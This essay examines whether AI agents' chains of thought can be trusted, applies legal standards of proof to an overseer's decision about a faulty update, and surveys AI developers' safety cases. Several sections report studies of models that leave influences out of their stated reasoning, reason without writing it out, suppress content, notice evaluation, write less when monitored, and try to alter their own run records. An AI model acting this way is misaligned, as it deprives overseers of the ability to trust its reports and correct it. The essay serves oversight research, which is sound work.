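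*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 498 questions, 12 open-weight models and six kinds of misleading hint, including appeals to the user's opinion and clues hidden in the question's metadata. In 10,506 cases a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and in 55.4% of these its thinking and its visible answer diverged. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and five of the 12 models were above 84%. As the title suggests, the main worry is that a model's thinking may contain something its answer leaves out, so an overseer who receives only a final report should ask for the chain of thought too.

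These figures include some cases in which the hint probably had no effect. The experiment counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, and a model that would have got a four-option question wrong anyway would match the hint about a third of the time by chance. Counting only answers that changed when the hint was added, as the Stanford professor test does, removes most of this problem.

A model can also mention a hint without relying on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore used three language models to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning a reason for the answer. The judges were not to count a model's reasoning as faithful to the hint if it mentioned the hint but then worked out the answer independently. But they read only the first 4,000 characters of each chain, so they could have missed a later admission.

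*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might prompt a model to recall a fact about option B, which the model might then write down and rely on. Its account would be incomplete but not false, like most explanations people give. The paper's experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

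Whether such an omission matters depends on how the influence affected the investigation. If the remark in the support ticket only made the agent examine the update first, leaving it out does little harm. If the remark led the agent to skip testing the disk, the overseer needs to know about it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether a model's chain of thought influences its answer. The researchers inserted a short passage into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave out something it would normally include, such as Einstein. The stated reason was sometimes mild (pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name) and sometimes outrageous (hatred of humans). The paper reports that the passages affected the models' answers and that the models did not admit it. So written reasoning can help to cause an answer even when the model's later explanation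 of that answer is unreliable. Reading what an agent wrote at the time is therefore a better way to learn why it reached a conclusion than asking it afterwards.

A chain of thought that mentions no improper influence is more reassuring if the agent usually mentions the influences that sway it. Suppose such influences sway 20% of an agent's conclusions, and the agent never mentions one that had no effect. If it mentions 80% of the real ones, finding no mention lowers the probability that something swayed the conclusion from 0.20 to about 0.05. If it mentions only 5% of them, the probability falls only to about 0.19.

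### Systems that are becoming harder to monitor

Companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its chain of thought or both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a looser requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used may still reveal that an agent is about to delete the wrong table.

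*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that reading a model's chain of thought worked better than watching its actions alone, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match the ability of a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it would use more computation.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition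 student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

If a model can do that much without writing, an overseer can't assume that it needed the five written steps in the argument about the damaged records to reach its conclusion. The result may not apply directly to an agent investigating a database. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but the agent has to run searches, and those leave records.

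AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. METR gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about their reasoning. Their average success rate at controlling their reasoning on different tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

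Some models also write as though they may have a reader. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one AISI test, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Such reasoning is somewhat less like behaviour that an observer interprets and more like testimony addressed to a reader. Test results also become less informative, because a model that suspects a test may reason differently in ordinary use.

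Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this trend to how companies improve their models. Models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and both reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. The results are compatible because the newer study measured abilities that could make monitoring harder. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

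AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### When an unfaithful argument still counts

One view is that an unfaithful chain of thought is worthless as evidence because it describes a process that did not take place. The opposite view is that anyone can check an argument on its merits, regardless of who wrote it or why.

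The second view is right about proofs, since a computer-checked proof is valid even if the model copied its answer from a hint. It is also right about any step whose support the overseer can examine in full, such as a calculation from figures that both sides accept.

The first view is right about reports of what an agent observed. The report "I searched the log and found nothing" gives the overseer reason to believe the log is empty only if the agent would probably have written something else after finding an entry. If it would have written the same sentence either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the report is not evidence about the log.

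Most AI arguments combine the two, and checking each part separately is not quite enough. An agent that has already settled on an answer can support it with true statements and leave out the evidence against it. Suppose ten independent clues bear on whether the update caused the damage. Each clue that points to the update multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each clue that points away divides them by 1.5. The agent reports three clues that point to the update, and the overseer confirms all three. If the agent found only those three, they multiply the odds by about 3.4. But if it found all ten and the other seven point away, the full set divides the odds by about 5, even though every statement in the report is true.

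Faithfulness therefore matters even when every fact stated in an argument is correct, unless those facts prove the conclusion regardless of what else is true. The overseer needs to know what the agent found but didn't mention.

### Checking reports and changing steps

The overseer can begin by marking which steps depend on what the agent reports. In the damaged-records argument, anyone can judge whether the conclusion follows from steps 1 to 4. But the agent reported the search results itself, so someone should compare them with the tools' logs.

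Those records need some checking too. Schum asks whether physical evidence is what people take it to be, whether the process that made it gives consistent results, and whether it is accurate. He recalls a mislabelled intelligence photograph that analysts thought was two days old when it was about two weeks old. A log from the wrong server could similarly mislead an overseer without any dishonesty. The company should also store its records where the agent cannot change them. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records, although they said so openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning.

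An overseer can also find evidence that the agent left out by reading the records. They could list every file the agent opened and every search it ran, and look first at those missing from the final report.

Another approach is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the agent blames the update in ten runs out of ten. The overseer restarts it from the point where it recorded the log times, but alters those times so that the update ran after the damage began. The argument depends on the order of events, which is a link, so the agent should stop blaming the update. If it still blames the update in nine runs out of ten, its conclusion probably doesn't depend on the written argument. An unchanged answer would be less worrying if the altered step were a strand, because good reasoning can survive the loss of one strand.

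The same method can test for an influence that the agent never mentioned. If the overseer deletes the remark from the support ticket and the agent then blames the update in only four runs out of ten, the remark probably influenced its conclusion. Each condition needs several runs because answers can vary by chance.

The overseer should also read the new runs, because an agent might keep blaming the update for a good reason, such as having found the true times in another log. A step that changes the answer is only one of the things the answer depends on, so these tests can expose an unfaithful argument but can't show that the agent has reported every influence.

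## How strong the proof should be before anyone acts

Based on the agent's chain of reasoning alone, the probability that the update damaged the customer records is about 0.63. It rises to about 0.94 if the update also damaged an intact copy. Whether either figure is high enough depends on what the overseer plans to do and how much harm a mistake would do. Courts handle this problem by setting a standard of proof, the amount of support a claim needs before a decision-maker may treat it as established.

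### Three legal standards

American courts use three standards. The probabilities in the table are interpretations by scholars, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | Above 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil decisions, such as committing someone to hospital | 0.75 to 0.8 |
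| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | About 0.95 |

Courts seldom define standards of proof with numbers. One federal appeals court warned in 1988 that attempts to define reasonable doubt only "muddy the water". But the standards differ enough to change results. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but a victim's family later won a civil case against him under the lower civil standard.

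*Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* (Pardo, 2025) describes standards of proof as ways of dividing the risk of error. Under the preponderance standard, both sides run roughly the same risk of losing a case they should have won. Higher standards put more of that risk on the side with the burden of proof, which loses if its evidence falls short.

Courts need a rule about who bears the burden of proof because they have to reach a decision. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge is not allowed to answer that the matter is unclear. An overseer can often wait for more evidence, but the update stays in place in the meantime, so waiting also carries a risk.

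### Working out the threshold from the costs

Let *p* be the probability that a conclusion is true. Acting on it is a mistake if it is false, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times the cost of wrongly acting. The expected cost of holding back is p times the cost of wrongly not acting. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of wrongly acting / (cost of wrongly acting + cost of wrongly not acting)

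If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for a conviction is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, it is 0.5. (Some scholars also count the benefits of correct decisions, which can move the threshold.)

Suppose that wrongly withdrawing the update would do nine times as much harm as wrongly leaving it in place, because the update closed a serious security hole and the company can restore damaged records from backups. If the agent's chain is the only evidence, the probability that the update is at fault is 0.63. Withdrawing it then has an expected harm of 0.37 × 9, or about 3.3, compared with 0.63 for leaving it, so the overseer should leave it in place. If the test on the copy also points to the update, the probability is 0.94. The expected harm is then about 0.5 for withdrawing the update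 and 0.94 for leaving it, so the overseer should withdraw it.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a rough estimate is enough here. A probability of 0.63 is too low to justify withdrawing the update if wrongly withdrawing it does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly leaving it in place, and 0.94 is high enough if that ratio is below about 17. Any ratio between those two leads to the same decisions.

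A high standard of proof can increase the number of mistakes while reducing the total harm they do. Suppose an overseer has to rule on 100 conclusions, each with a 0.8 probability of being true. Accepting them all would lead to about 20 wrong acceptances, while a standard of 0.9 would lead the overseer to reject them all, including about 80 true ones. But if a wrong acceptance does nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the 20 wrong acceptances would do as much harm as 180 wrong rejections, so rejecting them all would do less harm. Pardo argues more generally that a standard of proof can affect the number of errors, against the philosopher Larry Laudan, who held that it only divides them between the parties.

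### One conclusion and several possible actions

Legal scholars disagree about whether the standard of proof should vary with the stakes of a case. An overseer has less reason to keep it fixed, because the same conclusion can support actions with very different consequences. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Action | Cost if the update is not to blame | Cost of not doing it if the update is to blame | Probability needed |
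|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sending the update to new customers | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Withdraw it from every customer | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Erase everything customers entered since the update | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |

At 0.63, the overseer should stop sending out the update but not withdraw it. At 0.94, withdrawing it is also justified, but erasing customers' work is not. Pausing the update needs little proof mainly because the company can resume sending it at any time, whereas the company could never recover the erased work.

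Reversible actions can also produce evidence. The company could withdraw the update from 1% of its customers and see whether new damage stops there. But an action is only reversible in practice if someone keeps looking for reasons to reverse it. If everyone stops investigating after a provisional withdrawal, the real cause may go unnoticed.

The same costs show whether another test is worth running. With a probability of 0.63 and no test, the best choice is to leave the update in place, at an expected cost of 0.63. Suppose the overseer runs the update on an intact copy and withdraws it only if the copy is damaged. On the earlier figures, the test damages the copy 90% of the time if the update is to blame and 9% of the time if it is not. The expected cost is then:

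0.37 × 0.09 × 9 + 0.63 × 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.36

The test therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.27, so it is worth running if the loss from running it is less than about a quarter of the loss from wrongly leaving the update in place. Checking the server's clock would not help with this decision, because the overseer would leave the update in place whatever the result.

### What a 0.9 standard requires of each step

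If a conclusion needs *n* independent steps, all equally reliable, and the standard for the whole argument is *s*, each step needs a probability of *s* to the power 1/*n*:

| Standard for the whole argument | Each of 5 steps | Each of 50 steps | Each of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 0.75 | 94.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

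None of the five steps in the damaged-records argument reaches 97.9%.

It may be easier to think of the standard as a limit on total doubt, which the overseer can divide unevenly among the steps. A standard of 0.9 allows 10% in total, so the overseer could allow 6% for a claim that is hard to check and 1% for each of four others. The probability that at least one step is wrong can't exceed the sum of the doubts, so if they add up to no more than 10%, the probability that every step is right is at least 0.9, whether or not the errors are independent. This requirement is only slightly stricter than one that assumes independence. With five equal steps, each must be at least 98% likely to be right, instead of 97.9%.

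These requirements apply only to steps that are necessary for the conclusion. Even so, it is very hard to verify that a long chain meets them. To be reasonably confident that a kind of step is right 99.9% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 varied examples without a mistake. Most investigations have no such record, so an overseer who wants 90% confidence in a conclusion that rests on 100 uncertain steps will usually have to ask for something else, such as a shorter argument, steps that software can check exactly, or a separate test of the conclusion.

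### Whether the evidence is complete enough

Two conclusions can be equally probable even if one rests on a thorough investigation and the other on a glance at a log. They differ in the weight of evidence, which is how complete the evidence is, not how strongly it favours one side. The economist John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New relevant evidence adds weight even if it doesn't change the probability.

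The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should have all the evidence one would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation. If some is missing, the party with the burden of proof should lose, even if the available evidence makes that party's claim probable.

Comparing expected harms supports part of this view. Suppose the evidence so far gives a probability of 0.9 that the update is to blame, but nobody has opened the disk's health report. The report has an 88% chance of showing a sound disk, which would raise the probability to 0.97, and a 12% chance of showing a failing one, which would lower it to 0.4. As before, count the harm of wrongly keeping the update as 1 and the harm of wrongly withdrawing it as 9. Withdrawing the update now has an expected harm of 0.9. If the overseer reads the report first and withdraws the update only if the disk is sound, the expected harm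 falls to about 0.29. So even though 0.9 meets the standard, it would be foolish to act before reading the report, unless the delay would do serious harm.

The decision is harder when the missing evidence no longer exists. If a crash destroyed the report, the overseer can't improve on 0.9 by waiting. Refusing to act would then make sense only if the report's absence were suspicious, like the failure to test the creek water in *Masonite v. Hill*. The statistician and legal scholar David Kaye likewise argues that a court should lower the probability of a claim when the evidence for it is suspiciously thin.

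### The proof paradox

Some philosophers think even a high probability based on all the available evidence may not be enough to act on. In a well-known example, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and so can't say what colour it was. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town. The probability that one of its buses hit her seems to be 0.8, well above 0.5, yet most people feel she should not win her case on that figure alone, though many of them would accept the word of an eyewitness who was right 80% of the time.

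A criminal version of the paradox makes the conflict sharper. A video shows 99 of 100 prisoners killing a guard while one stands apart, but nobody can identify any of them. A prisoner whom prosecutors pick at random has a 0.99 probability of being guilty, yet convicting on this basis still seems wrong.

DNA evidence makes it hard to maintain that courts should never rely on statistics alone. Ross (2020), in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, describes a case where the only evidence against a suspect is a DNA match, with a 1 in 10 million chance that the sample came from someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some American appeals courts have held that such a match can be enough to convict.

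The philosopher Martin Smith suggests asking whether a mistake would need a special explanation. If the bus turned out to be red, nobody would need to explain why, since one bus in five is red. But if an eyewitness reported clearly seeing a blue bus and it turned out to be red, the mistake would need an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. Smith accepts that DNA evidence alone fails this test, because chance matches sometimes happen. Critics worry that the test would also rule out fingerprints and other evidence that courts have good reason to use.

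### Accepting a conclusion because the model is usually right

An overseer who can't follow an agent's reasoning might accept its conclusion because the agent has been right 80% of the time. Whether this resembles the ownership figure or the eyewitness depends on how the agent earned its record. Suppose a company has reviewed 100 incidents, 80 of which updates caused, and tried two agents on all of them:

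| | Agent that always blames the update | Agent that investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when an update was to blame | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Right answers when something else was to blame | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Probability that an update is to blame when the agent says so | 80% | 94% |

The first agent's answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the 80% reflects only how common faulty updates are. The second agent's answer has a likelihood ratio of 4, which makes it about as informative as the testimony of a fairly good eyewitness. The overseer therefore needs to know an agent's false-alarm rate as well as its accuracy.

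The overseer also has to decide which record applies. The second agent might be right in 80% of all incidents but only 40% of those in which a server's clock was wrong, and the overseer may not know whether this is one of them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It also affects other evidence, since a witness may belong both to the class of people who give detailed descriptions and to the class of nervous people. The problem is a reason to look for the record that best matches the case, and to be careful when none matches closely.

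For routine decisions, a good track record may be enough for an overseer to accept an AI agent's conclusions. If the agent sorts 1,000 reports and gets 950 right, and staff can easily correct the other 50, reading its reasoning every time could take more work than fixing the errors. The argument is weaker when a mistake harms a particular person. Suppose a bank closes an account only because 95% of customers with similar accounts were committing fraud. An honest customer could have done nothing to avoid this, and the bank did not consider the customer's own conduct. The philosopher Christian Dahlman argues similarly that court verdicts based only on such statistics give people no added reason to obey the law.

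### Stable probabilities and better explanations

Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, proposes that a court should find against a defendant only if the probability of guilt is both high and stable. The probability is stable if it stays above one half whichever relevant possibility compatible with guilt the court assumes. In the prison case, the court might assume that the innocent prisoner is either the defendant or one other named prisoner. Each is equally likely to be innocent, so the probability that the defendant is guilty falls from 0.99 to 0.5, and the court should acquit. With an eyewitness, the only relevant possibilities are that the witness is right or wrong, and the probability of guilt is stable. Günther would set the threshold for a high probability at 0.5 in civil cases and about 0.9 in criminal ones.

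The philosopher Julia Staffel objects that stability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Suppose one of four people entered a match without paying, and their probabilities of guilt are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. The first person's 0.6 is stable. But if the court also considers an unrelated coin toss, one possibility is that the first person is innocent or the coin landed tails. Given that possibility, the probability that the first person is guilty falls to 3/7. Günther replies that a sensible court ignores irrelevant possibilities.

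That reply deals with the coin, but an overseer still faces the difficulty. Suppose exactly one of an agent's last 100 conclusions is wrong and nobody knows which. If the overseer considers all 100 together, none of the conclusions is stable, just as in the case of the court and the prisoners. But if the overseer considers one conclusion alone, the only possibilities are that it is right or wrong, and its probability of 0.99 is stable. The theory therefore does not settle whether a track record is enough.

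A looser version of the test is still useful. The overseer can list the main ways an argument could go wrong and ask whether the conclusion would still be more likely than not in each case. In the damaged-records network, the conclusion's probability starts at 0.62 but falls to 0.30 if the clock was wrong and to 0.26 if something else wrote to the table. If the update also damages an intact copy, and that result is given the more cautious likelihood ratio of 10, those figures rise to about 0.81 and 0.78, so the conclusion remains more likely than not in either case.

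Pardo thinks the paradox arises from two mistaken assumptions, that the ownership figure measures the strength of the evidence and that the legal standard is a probability. Pardo and Ronald Allen hold that courts instead compare the two sides' explanations. In a criminal case, a plausible innocent explanation is enough for an acquittal even if the prosecution's explanation is better. The Blue Bus example gives too little detail to compare explanations, so Pardo considers it an incomplete case rather than a paradox. American law also allows some statistical evidence. In 2016, the Supreme Court let workers suing Tyson Foods each rely on an average for their group.

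On this view, "the agent is usually right" does not explain the damage to the records, so the overseer has nothing to compare with a rival explanation. This is a good reason to ask for more than a track record when more is available. But Pardo's account also relies on opposing parties to propose the rival explanations, and an AI agent reporting to an overseer usually has no opponent. The overseer would have to appoint a person or another AI system as the opponent, and could not assume that this opponent had thought of every serious alternative.

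### Four rules an overseer could adopt

The table below applies four possible rules to the decision to withdraw the update.

| Rule | On the agent's chain alone | After the update damages an intact copy |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion needs a probability of 0.9 | Fails at 0.63 | Passes at 0.94 |
| Each link needs a probability of 0.979 | Steps 2 and 3 fail at about 0.9 | Both pass at about 0.98 |
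| The conclusion must be more probable than its best rival | Passes | Passes |
| Someone must test the weakest step | Fails until someone checks step 4 | Fails until someone checks step 4 |

A threshold for the probability of the whole conclusion fits the decision best, because the overseer can set it according to the action's downsides. It normally puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. If the action does little harm and is easy to reverse, the threshold can be low enough to shift the burden to whoever opposes it. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, anyone who wants to keep sending out the update has to show that it is at least 90% likely to be harmless. However, the rule is only as reliable as the probability estimate, and an agent's own estimate may be badly wrong.

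If each link must meet a threshold, the agent has to prove every claim that its conclusion depends on. As with the elements of a legal claim, this exposes bad arguments quickly, but it can't show that an argument is good enough unless the threshold rises with the number of links. In the damaged-records case, the update could have caused the damage only if it ran before the damage occurred and wrote to the table, so the test on the copy, which is evidence that the update was the cause, also supports those two links.

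Comparing the conclusion with its best rival treats both sides equally and doesn't require precise probabilities. It suits a choice between two actions that are equally easy to reverse. It is too weak for withdrawing the update, because the best explanation may still have a probability far below 0.9. Pardo describes a stricter version for criminal cases, which would require the agent to answer every plausible rival. An employee's script is a plausible rival before the test on the copy. After the test, the remaining worry is an older fault that the previous version shared, which the overseer can check for by running that version on a second copy.

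A duty to test the weakest step puts the burden on the agent, which can often run the test more easily than anyone else. But the weakest step may not be the best one to test. Even confirming that nothing else wrote to the table would raise the probability to only 0.72, too low to justify withdrawing the update under a 0.9 standard. It would be better to require whichever practical test is most likely to change the decision, which here is the test on an intact copy. The duty to test matters most before an irreversible action, when there will be no second chance to find a mistake.

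The best combination is probably to set a separate threshold for each action that the conclusion must meet, and to require any practical tests that could change the decision. The other two rules can help the overseer decide which arguments deserve that effort.

### What AI developers require of themselves

Developers face a much larger version of this decision when they consider whether to train or release a new AI system. Many now say they want to base it on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) places the burden on developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

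In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

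The September guidelines require someone to argue against the safety case, as an opposing party would in a trial. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must begin a plan to pause every affected run.

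Giving each reviewer a veto raises the standard of proof without specifying what it is. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time and each object to a sound case 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three miss the flaw only 2.7% of the time, but at least one objects to a sound case 27% of the time. Accepting more mistaken objections to miss fewer flaws may be worthwhile when the danger is great and a pause is easy to end. The protection is weaker if the reviewers share blind spots, which is likely when they all read the same documents.

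Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building safety cases, deals with the doubts that remain after such a review. Its users search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or an inference might be wrong, and try to answer each one. They may accept a doubt they cannot remove, but they must do so deliberately and record the decision in the case. An overseer who withdrew the update at 0.94 would record that an older fault could still be the cause of the damaged records. Engineers would then know what to examine first if the damage continued.

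Developers' public rules seldom specify how confident anyone has to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, prohibits deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". It doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be or how sure the company must be of its size. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). 卜's account of the September guidelines identifies who must approve a safety case but gives no probability that the case must reach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that developers' policies set conditions for halting work if their safeguards are "insufficient", which leaves the same questions open.

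Legal requirements are beginning to apply as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The nearest example of a standard stated in words is the "more likely than not" test for expert testimony in Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which is far too low for releasing a system that could do great harm. If wrongly releasing the system were 99 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the developer would need a probability of at least 0.99 that it was safe. If the safety case depended on 50 independent claims, all of them necessary, each would have to be about 99.98% certain.
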